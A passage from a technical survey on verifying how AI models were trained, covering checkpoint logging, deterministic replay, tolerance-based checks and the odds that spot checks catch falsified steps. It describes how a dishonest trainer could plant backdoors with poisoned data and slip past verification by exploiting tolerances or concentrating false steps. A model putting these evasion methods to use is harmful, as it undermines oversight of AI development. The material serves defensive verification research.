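A rolling window reduces storage further. In Nguyen and colleagues' scheme, the trainer keeps the current epoch's checkpoints, publishes their Merkle root, saves the segments the verifier draws and deletes the rest. This cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17 compared with keeping every checkpoint. However, their models had no more than about 500,000 weights, and they did not build the ledger. In the Llama-sized example, a window of 10,000 steps with a state every 250 steps would hold 40 states, or 162 terabytes, instead of 16.2 petabytes.

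Deleting states limits what anyone can check later. If the model misbehaves a year after training and investigators suspect a stretch of the run that the verifier never sampled, the checkpoints from that stretch will be gone. A trainer could keep one full state from each window, which would add about 405 terabytes over the run. Investigators would then have to repeat up to 10,000 steps, or 1 percent of the run, to recover a deleted state. The recovered state would match its published hash only if the repeated steps reproduced every bit exactly.

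### Crashes, restarts and skipped data

So far each state has had exactly one successor, but interruptions complicate real training runs. Meta counted 466 interruptions during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips. It had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or for changes to the configuration or data. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta attributed about 78 percent of these to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a smaller run, which trained a 65-billion-weight model on 480 chips. Hardware problems arose almost every week, and the failure of one chip meant restarting the whole job from the latest checkpoint.

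Suppose the last checkpoint is from step 10,000 and a chip fails at step 10,120. The trainer returns to the checkpoint and runs steps 10,001 to 10,120 again, so the log now has two entries for each of these steps. The trainer should keep the earlier entries, since a log that allows deletions also allows tampering, and add a restart entry. This entry should contain the hash of the restored checkpoint, the position in the data, the state of the random number generator, the reason for the restart and any change of machines. If nothing else has changed and the calculation is exactly reproducible, the two sets of hashes should match, which gives the verifier a check that doesn't require rerunning the steps.

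The restart is harder to check if the trainer deliberately skips some of the data. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) lists sudden jumps in the error among the reasons for restarting a job. The trainer may then skip the batches that seemed to cause the jump. If the record gives only a seed for shuffling the data, a verifier will load the skipped batches and get different weights. The trainer must therefore log which batches it skipped and where it resumed in the data.

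To check procedural integrity, a verifier needs only the steps that led to the final model, but abandoned steps also matter because, without them, a trainer could run ten continuations from one checkpoint, keep the one it liked best and report a single uneventful run. The abandoned entries would also show whether the trainer restarted to escape an unfavourable random check. Liu and Sharma block such retries by allowing one attempt per registered run and rejecting any run that the trainer aborts. Applied strictly, this rule would have disqualified Meta's run within hours. A practical version would let the trainer resume but require it to pass the checks already drawn for the abandoned steps.

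Some faults do not stop the run. Meta's list of suspected hardware problems includes silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance's monitoring system found 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones in three months on 9,600 chips. The system detected implicit failures from jumps in the error or the gradients, after they had affected training. If the trainer keeps such a step, even an honest trainer's record will fail when a verifier repeats the step. Logs of which chip did which work, and of the errors it reported, would help an investigator tell a fault from tampering, but they would not prove the trainer's innocence, since a dishonest trainer could also blame a chip.

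### Settings that people change during the run

Some changes are planned. Meta started training the largest Llama 3 model with batches of 4 million tokens, then doubled the batch size after 252 million tokens and again after 2.87 trillion. If the trainer puts a schedule like this into the code or settings before the run begins, a verifier can work out the batch size for any step.

Teams make other changes in response to what they learn during a run. Meta raised the share of non-English and mathematical text during training, added more recent web pages, and reduced the share of data it later judged to be lower quality. *MoFa* (2025) lists adjusting settings and reallocating machines among the interventions that interrupt long runs. A record that fixes the data mix once at the start cannot cover later changes to it.

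Nguyen and colleagues deal with this by separating exploration from the run that the verifier checks. The scientist experiments freely, then publishes a full plan and trains according to it. If the plan fails, the scientist publishes another one and starts again. This suits a model that trains in seconds, as theirs did, but a company would not discard two months of work to change its data mix. A large run needs a way to amend its plan. Each amendment should list the old and new settings, the first step it affects, and the reason for the change, and carry the approver's signature. The trainer should publish it before the run reaches the first affected step. Otherwise, the trainer could wait for a verifier to find a discrepancy and then present the discrepancy as a change of plan.

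Amendments also make it harder to say what the trainer promised. If the trainer may amend anything, almost any run can be procedurally sound. A useful certificate would therefore list the amendments and mark the ones the original plan allowed.

### One step on thousands of chips

In each training step on a large cluster, the chips divide the batch, the model or both, and exchange partial results over a network before they update the weights. To repeat the step, a verifier needs to know how many chips took part, how they divided the work, in what order they combined their results, and which versions of the communication software they used. Replacing a machine after a crash can change some of these details.

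Splitting the model across chips makes hashing easier. If 16,384 chips each held an equal part of an 810-gigabyte model, each would have to hash only about 49 megabytes of weights. A Merkle tree could combine the results into one root for the step. The tree also needs a fixed layout, so that a verifier with a different number of chips can put the parts back in the right order.

A trainer could also record a hash of every chip's contribution to the gradient. At 32 bytes for each of 16,384 chips, the hashes would take up about 524 kilobytes per step, or 524 gigabytes over a million steps. A verifier could use them to trace a wrong result to a group of chips, whereas the final weights alone would let the verifier detect only that the step was wrong.

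### Merged models

Meta averaged several checkpoints to produce the final pre-trained version of Llama 3. During post-training it also averaged models trained with different data or settings. Like the K2 Team's merger of its five specialists, this averaging uses no batch of data, so T cannot describe it.

Merging models needs a separate kind of entry in the record, which lists the hashes of all the input models, the share of each in the mixture, the merging program and the hash of the result. A verifier can easily repeat the whole merge. It is harder to meet the other requirement, that every input model have its own record going back to its starting weights. If one of five specialist models lacks a record, its undeclared training can enter the final model even when the merge is done correctly.

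Fine-tuning someone else's model raises the same problem. Jia and colleagues require a separate proof for any pre-trained model that a trainer starts from. Liu and Sharma instead give the verifier the starting weights and assume that inspection would reveal undeclared information in them. That assumption is weak because inspecting the weights alone may not reveal a backdoor. Where no earlier record exists, a certificate can at least include the starting model's hash and a note that its origin is unverified.

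### Reinforcement learning

Because the model writes much of its own training data in reinforcement learning, the trainer has to carry out two further calculations before T can run, one to generate the texts and one to score them:

texts = G(weights, prompts, instructions, sampling settings, seed, tool replies)

scores = R(texts, grader)

If the trainer logs only the texts and scores, a verifier can check that they led to the new weights, but not that the model wrote the texts or that the grader gave those scores. A trainer could write harmful examples by hand, give them high scores and present them as the model's work.

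A fuller record would include the prompts and standing instructions, the weights that produced each text, the sampling settings and seed, and the grader's code or weights. The version of the weights needs its own entry because separate machines often generate texts with slightly older weights than the ones being trained. The instructions matter too, because in the experiments a few words about cheating changed the model's later behaviour. The texts take up little space. At four bytes per token, 16 million tokens come to 64 megabytes, less than a ten-thousandth of the size of an 810-gigabyte set of weights.

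Similar dependencies arise outside reinforcement learning. For one part of Llama 3's fine-tuning data, Meta's latest model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and a second model chose the best. Meta did six rounds of post-training, each with new examples from the latest models. To check where these examples came from, a verifier needs the model that wrote the answers, the model that chose among them, and the rejected answers. Meta trained the second model on human judgements of which answers were better, so its record leads back to those judgements. Nobody can re-run a person's judgement, so the best available evidence is the original, dated and signed by the reviewer.

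Outside tools pose the same problem. A model in training may search the web, run a program on another company's server or query a database. A web page may change before a verifier repeats the search, so the trainer has to save the reply as well as the query. The verifier can then use the saved reply to repeat the rest of the calculation, but has to trust that the trainer didn't invent it.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) covers a related problem for AI outputs that depend on human judgement, physical experiments or the web. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız prove that if the outside source signs each of its answers, a verifier can efficiently check any such computation without seeing the confidential data behind it. The same idea would work for training logs. A search company could sign its results, and a testing service could sign its scores. The signatures would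 rule out replies that the trainer made up, provided the trainer did not control the source. Ordinary web pages do not carry such signatures, so a trainer whose model browses the web can usually offer only its own copy of what the model read.

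## Checking a step by running it again

With a complete record, a verifier can check a training step by replaying it, which means running it again from the nearest saved state and comparing the hashes of the new weights and optimiser state with the recorded ones. If the hashes match, the declared inputs produce the recorded weights. The verifier learns very little from a mismatch, because changing a single bit of a file completely changes its hash. The trainer could have secretly used other data, or an honest trainer's chips could have rounded one number differently.

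### Why honest replays disagree

Computers store a model's weights as floating-point numbers, a kind of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart: 99,999,992, then 100,000,000, then 100,000,008. The computer rounds the result of every addition to the nearest of these, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged. The order of a sum can therefore change the answer:

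| Order of the sum | After the first operation | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 0 |
| (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 | 0 | 1 |

Exact arithmetic gives 1 both times. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different sums.

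Most AI training runs on GPUs, chips that split a long sum among many small processors and then combine the partial results. Some GPU programs add these results in whatever order the processors finish, so the same program on the same chip can give two different answers. Thinking Machines Lab points out that this is rarer than many people assume. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave identical bits, and a language model normally makes its predictions without any additions whose order varies. In training, such additions do occur when the program works backwards through the model to compute the gradient, usually in attention, the part of a language model that relates the tokens of a text to one another.

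The order can also depend on the batch size and the hardware. Software may split a sum differently when the batch size changes, GPU models differ in their number of processors, and a cluster with more machines combines its gradients in a different pattern. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on one type gave identical results, but the three types produced different models. The distance between their weights grew during training, since each step started from the slightly different weights produced by the previous step.

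Bitwise determinism means that the same computation gives exactly the same bits every time. It is easier to achieve on one kind of machine than across several. A trainer who wants to repeat its own steps needs it on only one kind, but an outside verifier with other hardware needs it across different kinds, or a way to tell rounding differences from cheating.

### Recording how each number was rounded

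Srivastava and colleagues made different GPUs produce the same results by having the trainer record its rounding. The trainer calculates in 64-bit precision and rounds to 32 bits after each intermediate computation, such as a layer of the network. Differences between GPUs first appear in the last digits of the 64-bit numbers, and the rounding usually removes them.

Occasionally the trainer and the verifier round to different values. Suppose for simplicity that both round to whole numbers. If the trainer's GPU computes 2.5001 and the verifier's computes 2.4999, the trainer gets 3 and the verifier gets 2. The trainer logs that it rounded up, and the verifier uses this log to correct its 2 to a 3.

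But a verifier who always copied the trainer's rounding direction would introduce new errors. If the trainer computes 2.9999 and the verifier computes 3.0001, both round to 3. But the trainer rounded up to reach 3, so a verifier who copied that direction would get 4. For values this close to a whole number, the trainer logs "ignore" instead of a direction. The team set the threshold between logging a direction and logging "ignore" by measuring how far different GPUs diverge on each kind of computation.

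With these logs, the three GPU types produced identical weights when the team trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch and when it fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. The log for one GPT-2 step took about 20 megabytes, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights. The verifier had to correct only 20 to 25 numbers per step, fewer than one in ten million of those logged. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the verifier. The team lists the extra time for higher-precision arithmetic among the method's limitations.

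Once honest parties get identical weights, they can settle a dispute by binary search. The scheme is "optimistic", meaning the client accepts the model unless someone challenges it. A challenger repeats the whole run, builds a Merkle tree of the resulting hashes and compares its root with the trainer's. If the roots differ, they compare the hashes one level down. If the left-hand hashes differ, the first disagreement is in the first half of the run. Otherwise, it is in the second half. They continue down the tree until they find two neighbouring entries where the first matches and the second does not. For a run of 450,000 steps with a hash for each step, this takes 19 rounds.

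A judge only has to repeat the disputed step, starting from a state that both sides accept. Judging therefore takes little compute, but the challenger still has to repeat the full training run. If the trainer refuses to reveal a hash in time, the trainer loses the dispute.

The rounding log also gives a dishonest trainer some freedom, because the verifier follows the log when rounding values near the boundary. Srivastava and colleagues argue that a trainer could not use this to insert a backdoor of its choice, since every model it could reach this way still comes from the declared data and settings. They call for more research on what such a trainer could achieve. They also leave multi-GPU training, which large models need, to future work.

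### Deterministic software

Software can also produce exact agreement without a log by fixing the order of every sum. According to *DASH* (2026), a paper on speeding up deterministic training, industry increasingly treats such training as standard practice. Engineers want it mainly for debugging, because when the error jumps, they can repeat the same steps and see the same jump. *OpGuard*, a project of the University of Michigan and ByteDance by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, proposes comparing runs bit by bit to find faults in production training. Summary figures such as the average error are too noisy to show where two runs start to differ.

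*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its fourth generation of models, describes deterministic programs for pre-training, post-training and everyday use. GPU processors used to add their gradients to a shared total as they finished. Now each has its own total, and the program adds these totals in a fixed order. DeepSeek also replaced a standard library for matrix multiplication because its results could change with the batch size. DeepSeek calls the loss of speed minimal but gives no percentage. It rounds some gradients up or down at random before its chips exchange them, so a verifier would have to reproduce those random choices too for a full replay.

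*Determinism and reproducibility*, the chipmaker AMD's guide to its training software, is less encouraging. It recommends deterministic mode for debugging and validation but not for production runs. Users also have to keep the same number of GPUs, division of work and software versions. When AMD tested a small version of DeepSeek-V4 with its deterministic settings on, two components still gave varying results. Another configuration gave identical results but uses so much memory that it works only for short texts. DeepSeek wrote new programs for its own model, while the settings in AMD's guide mostly switch off fast features of general-purpose software. How much determinism slows training or increases memory use seems to depend heavily on how much engineering a trainer puts into it.

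### Repeating the text a model generates

In reinforcement learning, the verifier also has to reproduce the texts that the model wrote. A server that generates text handles many requests together, and the number of requests can change how it splits its sums. Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times, with random word choice switched off, and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to name Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". When the researchers kept the order of the sums the same regardless of the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical.

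Trainers have their own reason to want results that match exactly. In reinforcement learning, the program that generates text and the program that updates the weights often compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which can destabilise training. In a Thinking Machines Lab experiment, the model's reward collapsed partway through training. Training went smoothly when the two programs computed identical probabilities, though a statistical correction also prevented the collapse.

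Others have since built on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that two independent reinforcement learning runs of an 8-billion-weight model produced identical curves. SGLang, which generated text in those runs, could not yet run mixture-of-experts models deterministically, but DeepSeek's programs now cover them. These models use only part of the network for each token. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) deals with reinforcement learning systems that divide the model among chips in different ways. *Detent* (2026) describes deterministic text generation at close to normal speed.

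A verifier that can copy the trainer's set-up may not need special programs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that ordinary text-generation software produced identical bits when the GPU model, software versions, number format and division of the model among chips all stayed the same. The output still depended on the batch size, so a verifier would need to know which requests the trainer's server had processed together.

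### A model that outsiders can replay on their own hardware

Most of these systems so far require the verifier to have the same hardware as the trainer. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) set out to remove that requirement in *OPEN-1B*. They work for Gensyn, which sells computing from a network of machines it does not control and so has a commercial interest in checking work done elsewhere. They trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, in 80,957 steps. They published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Their software is designed to reproduce any of these steps bit for bit on NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors and Apple chips.

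Fixing the order of sums was not enough for this, because chips differ in other ways:

- Some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. The team's software always rounds twice.
- Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The software sets them to zero everywhere.
- Each make of chip has its own random-number generator. The team replaced these with a formula that computes each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence.

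The order of the training texts doesn't depend on how many machines take part. During a replay, a single machine does each GPU's share of the cluster's work in turn and adds up the gradients in the same order as the cluster did.

Replaying a step is slow. One of the team's servers, with eight GPUs, processed about 42,000 tokens per second. A single GPU working at an eighth of that speed would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step of 4.7 million tokens, about a day for the 100 steps between two checkpoints, and nearly two and a half years for the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check different steps. They write that the final hash proves the model was trained exactly as declared, but it proves this only once someone has replayed every step.

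Training with the reproducible software also took 5.2 times as long as with standard software on the full cluster of 48 GPUs, and hashing the state at every step reduced the speed by another 22 percent. The ratio was higher on a single server, at 6.8, because the cluster's slow network held back the standard software more. It might not fall as much on a cluster with a better network. The team saved time by using 8-bit numbers for much of the calculation. With the 16-bit format that their standard version used, the reproducible software took about 12 times as long on one server.

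The published costs vary widely, partly because they cover different kinds of work:

| Source | Work | Time compared with ordinary software |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Generating text | 1.6 times |
| LMSYS | Generating text for reinforcement learning | 1.3 times on average |
| *DASH* | Training with the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a common attention program | Up to 1.6 times |
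| *DeepSeek-V4* | Pre-training, post-training and everyday use | Slightly longer; no figure |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Pre-training with the same bits on different makes of chip | 5.2 times on 48 GPUs |

The first two figures date from September 2025, and both teams said their programs could still be improved. *DASH* made the backward pass of deterministic attention up to 1.28 times as fast. The last row differs from the others because its software can use only features that every supported chip has.

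### Accepting small differences

A verifier can avoid these drawbacks by accepting results that are close enough. Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and colleagues published in 2021, works this way. The trainer saves checkpoints and a list of the data used between them. The verifier repeats the training between some of the checkpoints, measures the distance between the resulting weights and the recorded ones, and accepts if that distance is below a threshold. Researchers later showed that a dishonest trainer could exploit this tolerance.

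In every scheme of this type, honest trainers fail because of rounding if the threshold is too low, and a trainer can make small undeclared changes if it is too high. Two newer schemes try to improve this trade-off, one by checking every step as it happens and the other by measuring something other than the weights.

### Proof-of-Training-Steps

*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes alternating between training and checking. The trainer takes one step and reports the batch, the settings and the new weights, and the verifier checks that step before training continues. If the trainer declares clean data but uses a poisoned batch, the verifier can stop the run before a backdoor develops.

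Repeating every step in full would double the computation needed for training, so the verifier recomputes only part of the update. The last layer of a language model turns the model's internal calculations into scores for possible next tokens, and the gradient calculation starts there and works backwards. The verifier therefore runs the batch through the whole model but calculates gradients only for the last layer or last few layers. It then measures the distance between the recomputed layers and the trainer's version, and compares it with a threshold set from repeated honest runs.

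Seddik and colleagues tested this on four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, from the Llama, Falcon and Qwen families. They fine-tuned the models with two kinds of backdoor, one that made a model refuse ordinary requests and one that made it comply with harmful ones. Checking a step was sometimes three times as fast as training it. When a tenth of the examples in a batch were poisoned, the last layer alone showed a clear difference in three of the four models, but for the fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, the poisoned share had to reach half.

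That exception matters because Llama was also the easiest to compromise. With a tenth of the batch poisoned, it refused 56 percent of requests containing the trigger, compared with 16 to 43 percent for the others. Checking up to five further layers made the attack on Llama easier to detect but took more computation. The method also detected trainers who ran one to three secret poisoned steps before reporting. After three such steps, the distance was more than three times what it was after a single poisoned step.

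The scheme is less reliable when the verifier checks several steps at once, because the verifier's copy keeps the earlier layers frozen while the trainer continues to update them. The trainer and verifier must also use identical hardware, and the scheme is poorly suited to LoRA fine-tuning, which does not train the last layer. Seddik and colleagues did not test pre-training or reinforcement learning, and they do not report a false-alarm rate.

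The design has two further limits. The comparison covers only the recomputed layers, so a trainer who directly edited an earlier layer would pass the check for that step, and the next check would start from the edited weights. A tenth of a batch is also much more data than an attacker may need to poison. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pre-training, and one such document would make up about 0.005 percent of a K2-Horizon step. An exact replay would expose even one undeclared document, but there is no evidence that comparing the last layers would.

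### Comparing gradients instead of weights

OVIG, the fine-tuning protocol by Su and colleagues, tolerates differences between GPUs but measures them in the gradients rather than the weights, for two reasons. Trainers often cap or rescale gradients before updating the weights, which can make a deviation look smaller in the weights than it was. And Proof-of-Learning reduces all the differences to one distance, which can hide a large change to a few weights.

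Before the run, the client or someone acting for it sets the boundary. They honestly run the same short stretch of training on several types of GPU. For every weight, they record the largest difference between the runs' gradients, both absolute and relative to the gradient's size. They summarise these differences as percentiles. A boundary might, for example, require half of the differences to lie below one value and 90 percent below another.

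To check an interval, the verifier loads the state the trainer saved at the start of the interval and replays the steps. It then computes two gradients on the same batch, one with the final weights from the replay and one with the trainer's final weights. If the differences between the two gradients exceed the boundary at any percentile, the interval fails. The verifier can save time by using only a random sample of the weights. For a part of Qwen3-4B with 24.9 million weights, a sample of 200,000 gave almost the same boundary and cut the time to calculate the percentiles from 7.3 seconds to 0.035 seconds.

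Su and colleagues calibrated the boundary on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, using language, image-recognition and image-generation models. After calibrating on the first 100 steps, they tested the next 3,000 honest steps and wrongly rejected at most 0.433 percent. They also tripled boundaries from one set-up for safety and tried them on another. The false rejection rate then averaged 0.055 percent and reached 1.1 percent in the worst case, when they applied a boundary from a mathematics dataset to general instructions.

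Even a rate of 1.1 percent would be a problem, because under OVIG's rules a trainer who fails one check loses its payment and part of its deposit. If a verifier checks 25 intervals and the errors are independent, an honest trainer would fail at least once about 24 percent of the time at this rate, compared with about 1.4 percent at the average rate. Setting a new boundary for each dataset would therefore be worth the effort.

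Su and colleagues tested the boundary against simulated trainers who skipped a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, calculated in lower precision or altered the data. OVIG rejected every attacked interval. They also simulated a trainer who knew the boundary and tried to change particular predictions without crossing it. This never succeeded within the boundary, though it succeeded for 86 to 100 percent of the targets, depending on the model, when there was no check.

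The team estimates that OVIG requires 14.3 percent more computation than unverified training when five verifiers each replay 5 percent of the intervals, with 2,000 steps per interval. The estimate is for a million-step run that trains only the 24.9-million-weight part of Qwen3-4B, and it excludes the computation needed to set the boundary. Replaying 10 percent instead raises the overhead to 28.4 percent. The team calculates that a method that logs rounding decisions would add 4.75 times as much computation in this setting and need over 1,000 times as much storage.

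OVIG covers only deviations that push the gradient differences over the boundary. It does not cover attacks on the optimiser state, although a trainer who can choose that state freely can steer each weight. The check also does not prevent small permitted differences from carrying over into later steps, because every replay starts from the trainer's own saved state. The guarantee is statistical and depends on how closely the real run resembles the runs used for calibration.

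### Can training be reproduced?

Aguirre and Millet's second premise was that nobody can check a bill of materials by retraining, because retraining costs too much and does not reliably give the same weights. The claim about reliability no longer holds in general. Default software still gives varying results, but a trainer can now choose software that doesn't. *OPEN-1B* shows this for a complete pre-training run on 48 GPUs, and *DeepSeek-V4* indicates that a leading developer has adopted deterministic programs at a much larger scale. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls bit-exact reproduction of large models a "tractable engineering problem", which fits this evidence. Berghoff was right that a record of everything the computation depends on fully determines the result, but that record has to include the order of additions in every sum.

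The trainer must make this choice before the run begins, because nobody can recover the order of the sums from an ordinary run afterwards. If the trainer's programs are deterministic only on one type of GPU, the verifier also needs that GPU, the same software versions and the same division of work, perhaps years later. Software that gives the same bits on any hardware would remove this problem, but a fivefold increase in training time would rule it out for the largest models. For these, exact replay is most realistic on the trainer's own cluster or an identical one, which limits who can do the checking. Tolerance-based checks allow more varied hardware, but their results so far come from fine-tuning language models of up to 4 billion weights and from smaller image models.

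Repeating the whole training run would still cost too much, so the verifier can afford to replay only a small share of the steps. The value of replay then depends on how likely that share is to include a false step.

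## How many steps must be checked

Recording a step takes far fewer resources than checking it. Hashes for a million steps fill 32 megabytes, but replaying every step takes as much computation as a second run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) note in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government checking developers this way would have to spend as much on computing as all of them combined. A verifier who has a hash for every step but replays 1 percent of the steps has checked 1 percent of the run. The other hashes only stop the trainer from altering its records after learning which steps the verifier chose.

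### The odds of missing a cheat

Suppose saved states divide a run into m intervals. In a of these the record is false, meaning that the declared inputs do not produce the recorded result. The verifier replays v intervals chosen at random. The first is honest with probability 1 − a/m. If it is, m − 1 intervals remain, of which a are false, so the second is honest with probability 1 − a/(m − 1), and so on. The chance that all v checks miss is

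(1 − a/m) × (1 − a/(m − 1)) × … × (1 − a/(m − v + 1)) ≈ (1 − a/m)^v.

The approximation is good while v is a small part of m. The formula also assumes that replaying a false interval always exposes it.

Berghoff gives the example of a run with 2,500 intervals, 5 of them false, in which the verifier checks 50. The exact formula gives a probability of 0.904 that the verifier misses all 5, so a verifier who repeats 2 percent of the training fails to detect this cheating about nine times in ten.

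The verifier is much more likely to catch a false step when 1 percent of the steps are false and it can check steps one at a time. The chance that v checks miss every false step is about 0.99^v, which first falls below 1 percent at v = 459. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the run.

If only one step in a million is false, the chance of finding it is simply v divided by a million, so 99 percent detection takes 990,000 checks. (The approximation fails here. It would require 4.6 million checks, because it allows the verifier to draw the same step repeatedly.)

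| False steps in a million | Checks for 99 percent detection | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990,000 | 99 percent |
| 10 | about 369,000 | 37 percent |
| 100 | about 45,000 | 4.5 percent |
| 1,000 | about 4,600 | 0.46 percent |
| 10,000 | 459 | 0.05 percent |

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) applies the same mathematics to altered blocks in compressed model files. It concludes that spot checks are impractical when very few blocks are altered and that a verifier who can recompute the whole file should do so.

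In practice a verifier replays whole intervals between saved states, which helps a trainer who packs false steps together. With a saved state every 250 steps, a million-step run has 4,000 intervals. If 10,000 false steps are scattered at random, about 92 percent of the intervals contain at least one, and replaying two intervals gives a 99 percent chance of finding a false step. If the trainer packs the same steps into 40 intervals, the verifier has to replay 433 intervals, or 11 percent of the run, for the same chance.

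Nguyen and colleagues compared the formula with real training runs of small models. Their cheating trainer stopped early and invented the rest of the record, and the verifier replayed 10 segments. When half the run was invented, no cheating run passed. When a tenth was invented, at most 35 percent should have passed according to the formula. Between 31 and 49 percent did, depending on the type of model. The 49 percent was mostly bad luck, because in 21 of the 22 runs that passed, no check landed on an invented segment. In the other run, the verifier checked the segment in which training had stopped, but 35 of that segment's 50 steps were genuine and the error fell within the tolerance.

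Random checks therefore work well against fraud that affects much of a run, such as skipping a tenth of the work or adding undeclared data throughout. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that checking 29 segments is enough to catch 95 percent of runs in which a tenth of the segments are invented. But their 10 checks would have only a 1.5 to 12 percent chance of catching a trainer who tampered with a single segment.

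### How few steps a harmful change needs

A single false interval can hide a large amount of undeclared training, as Berghoff pointed out. The trainer could train a copy of the model on poisoned data for thousands of steps, record the result as the outcome of one interval, and train honestly from there. The random checks would then have only one false interval to find. However, the weights may still change suspiciously far in that interval, and later honest training may weaken the backdoor created by the poisoned data.

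*GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) studies an attacker with less freedom, who controls the GPU that computes the gradients, while a protected processor applies every update and randomly chooses which steps to check. The paper notes that one update of unlimited size could in theory be enough for an attack. The protected processor therefore clips the gradients, limiting every value to a narrow range, so that no single step can change the model much.

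With clipping, attackers had to keep interfering over many steps to plant a backdoor in small image classifiers. Poisoning steps at random times did not work. Attackers who stopped after succeeding saw the backdoor fade and sometimes had to start again. Clipping barely affected the accuracy of honestly trained models if the learning rate was suitable. However, clipping limits the attacker only because the protected processor applies it, so a trainer who controls the whole system can ignore the limit in any step that nobody replays.

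Asvadishirehjini and colleagues also calculate that checking about a tenth of the steps catches the attacker more than 99.9 percent of the time when five steps in every 100,000 are false. By their formula, this takes about 138,000 checks, which is a tenth of the steps only if the run has about 1.4 million steps, 69 of them false. In a run of 100,000 steps with five false ones, checking a tenth would catch the attacker only 41 percent of the time.

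Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in language models with 250 poisoned documents, which gives a rough idea of the scale of such an attack. If a trainer secretly put each document into a different step of a run as long as K2-Horizon's pre-training, 250 of the 450,000 steps would be false, and about 8,200 single-step checks would give a 99 percent chance of detection. All 250 documents would also fit into one step, and the verifier would then need 445,500 checks for the same chance. The experiments mixed the documents through the training data, so they do not show whether putting them all in one step would work.

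None of this evidence establishes the smallest number of false steps that could harm a large language model. Since one interval can hide any amount of training, a cautious verifier has to assume that a single false step could do harm.

### Choosing where to look

The verifier could check suspicious intervals more often than others. Berghoff suggests favouring those in which the weights or the performance change much more than usual, since they may contain undeclared steps. But the trainer can spread a large change over several neighbouring intervals until none stands out. Random checks are then more likely to find a false interval, because there are more of them, but if the trainer needs only five false intervals in Berghoff's example, it still has a 90 percent chance of escaping detection.

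In Jia and colleagues' Proof-of-Learning, the verifier checks the largest updates. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that other researchers have since built false records that pass this test. It also argues that any fixed rule for what counts as suspicious invites cheating designed to avoid it.

A verifier can also concentrate checks on the parts of a run where tampering would be most useful. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) gives each step its own probability of being checked, while keeping the expected total the same. Suppose a verifier can make 10,000 checks in a million-step run and worries most about the last 10,000 steps, because little honest training follows them. Checking 30 percent of those steps uses 3,000 checks and leaves 7,000 for the rest of the run. The chance of catching a false step near the end then rises from 1 percent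 to 30 percent, while the chance for an earlier step falls from 1 percent to about 0.7 percent. But the verifier must know which steps matter most, and the paper's experiments check all steps with equal probability.

### Checking during the run, and checking every step lightly

Checking during training can reveal cheating before the trainer finishes or releases the model, though it does not make a random check more likely to land on a false step. Checking need not slow training much. In *GOAT*, the protected processor saves what it needs for a check and runs the check later, while the GPU continues with the next steps.

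The odds improve if the verifier checks every step. Proof-of-Training-Steps, by Seddik and colleagues, does this by recomputing only a model's last layers. Even when a check is three times as fast as a training step, checking every step adds about a third to the work of the run.

Choi and colleagues developed a much less expensive test that covers every interval. It relies on a model predicting text slightly better just after training on it. They measure this memorisation as

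M = average error on texts kept out of training − error on the text in question.

If the trainer used the declared texts in an interval, M should jump between the interval's first and last checkpoints. The verifier measures this change on a random 1 percent of the texts in each interval, which takes about 1.3 percent as much compute as the training run. It then replays any interval that looks wrong.

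The experiments mainly used GPT-2. The test detected invented checkpoints that lay on a straight line between two real ones. It also detected when the trainer secretly skipped some of the declared data. But it cannot detect added data directly, because the verifier does not know which texts to test. When the trainer added 50 percent more text of the same kind to an interval, or 5 percent more of a different kind, memorisation of the declared texts looked normal. The weights still moved unusually far, and replaying the interval could confirm the cheating.

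Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses modest additions in a few intervals and cannot yet find inserted backdoors. It also does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the data do not exist in advance. The test makes large frauds easier to find but does little to detect the small, concentrated changes that random checks also tend to miss.

### Deposits and penalties

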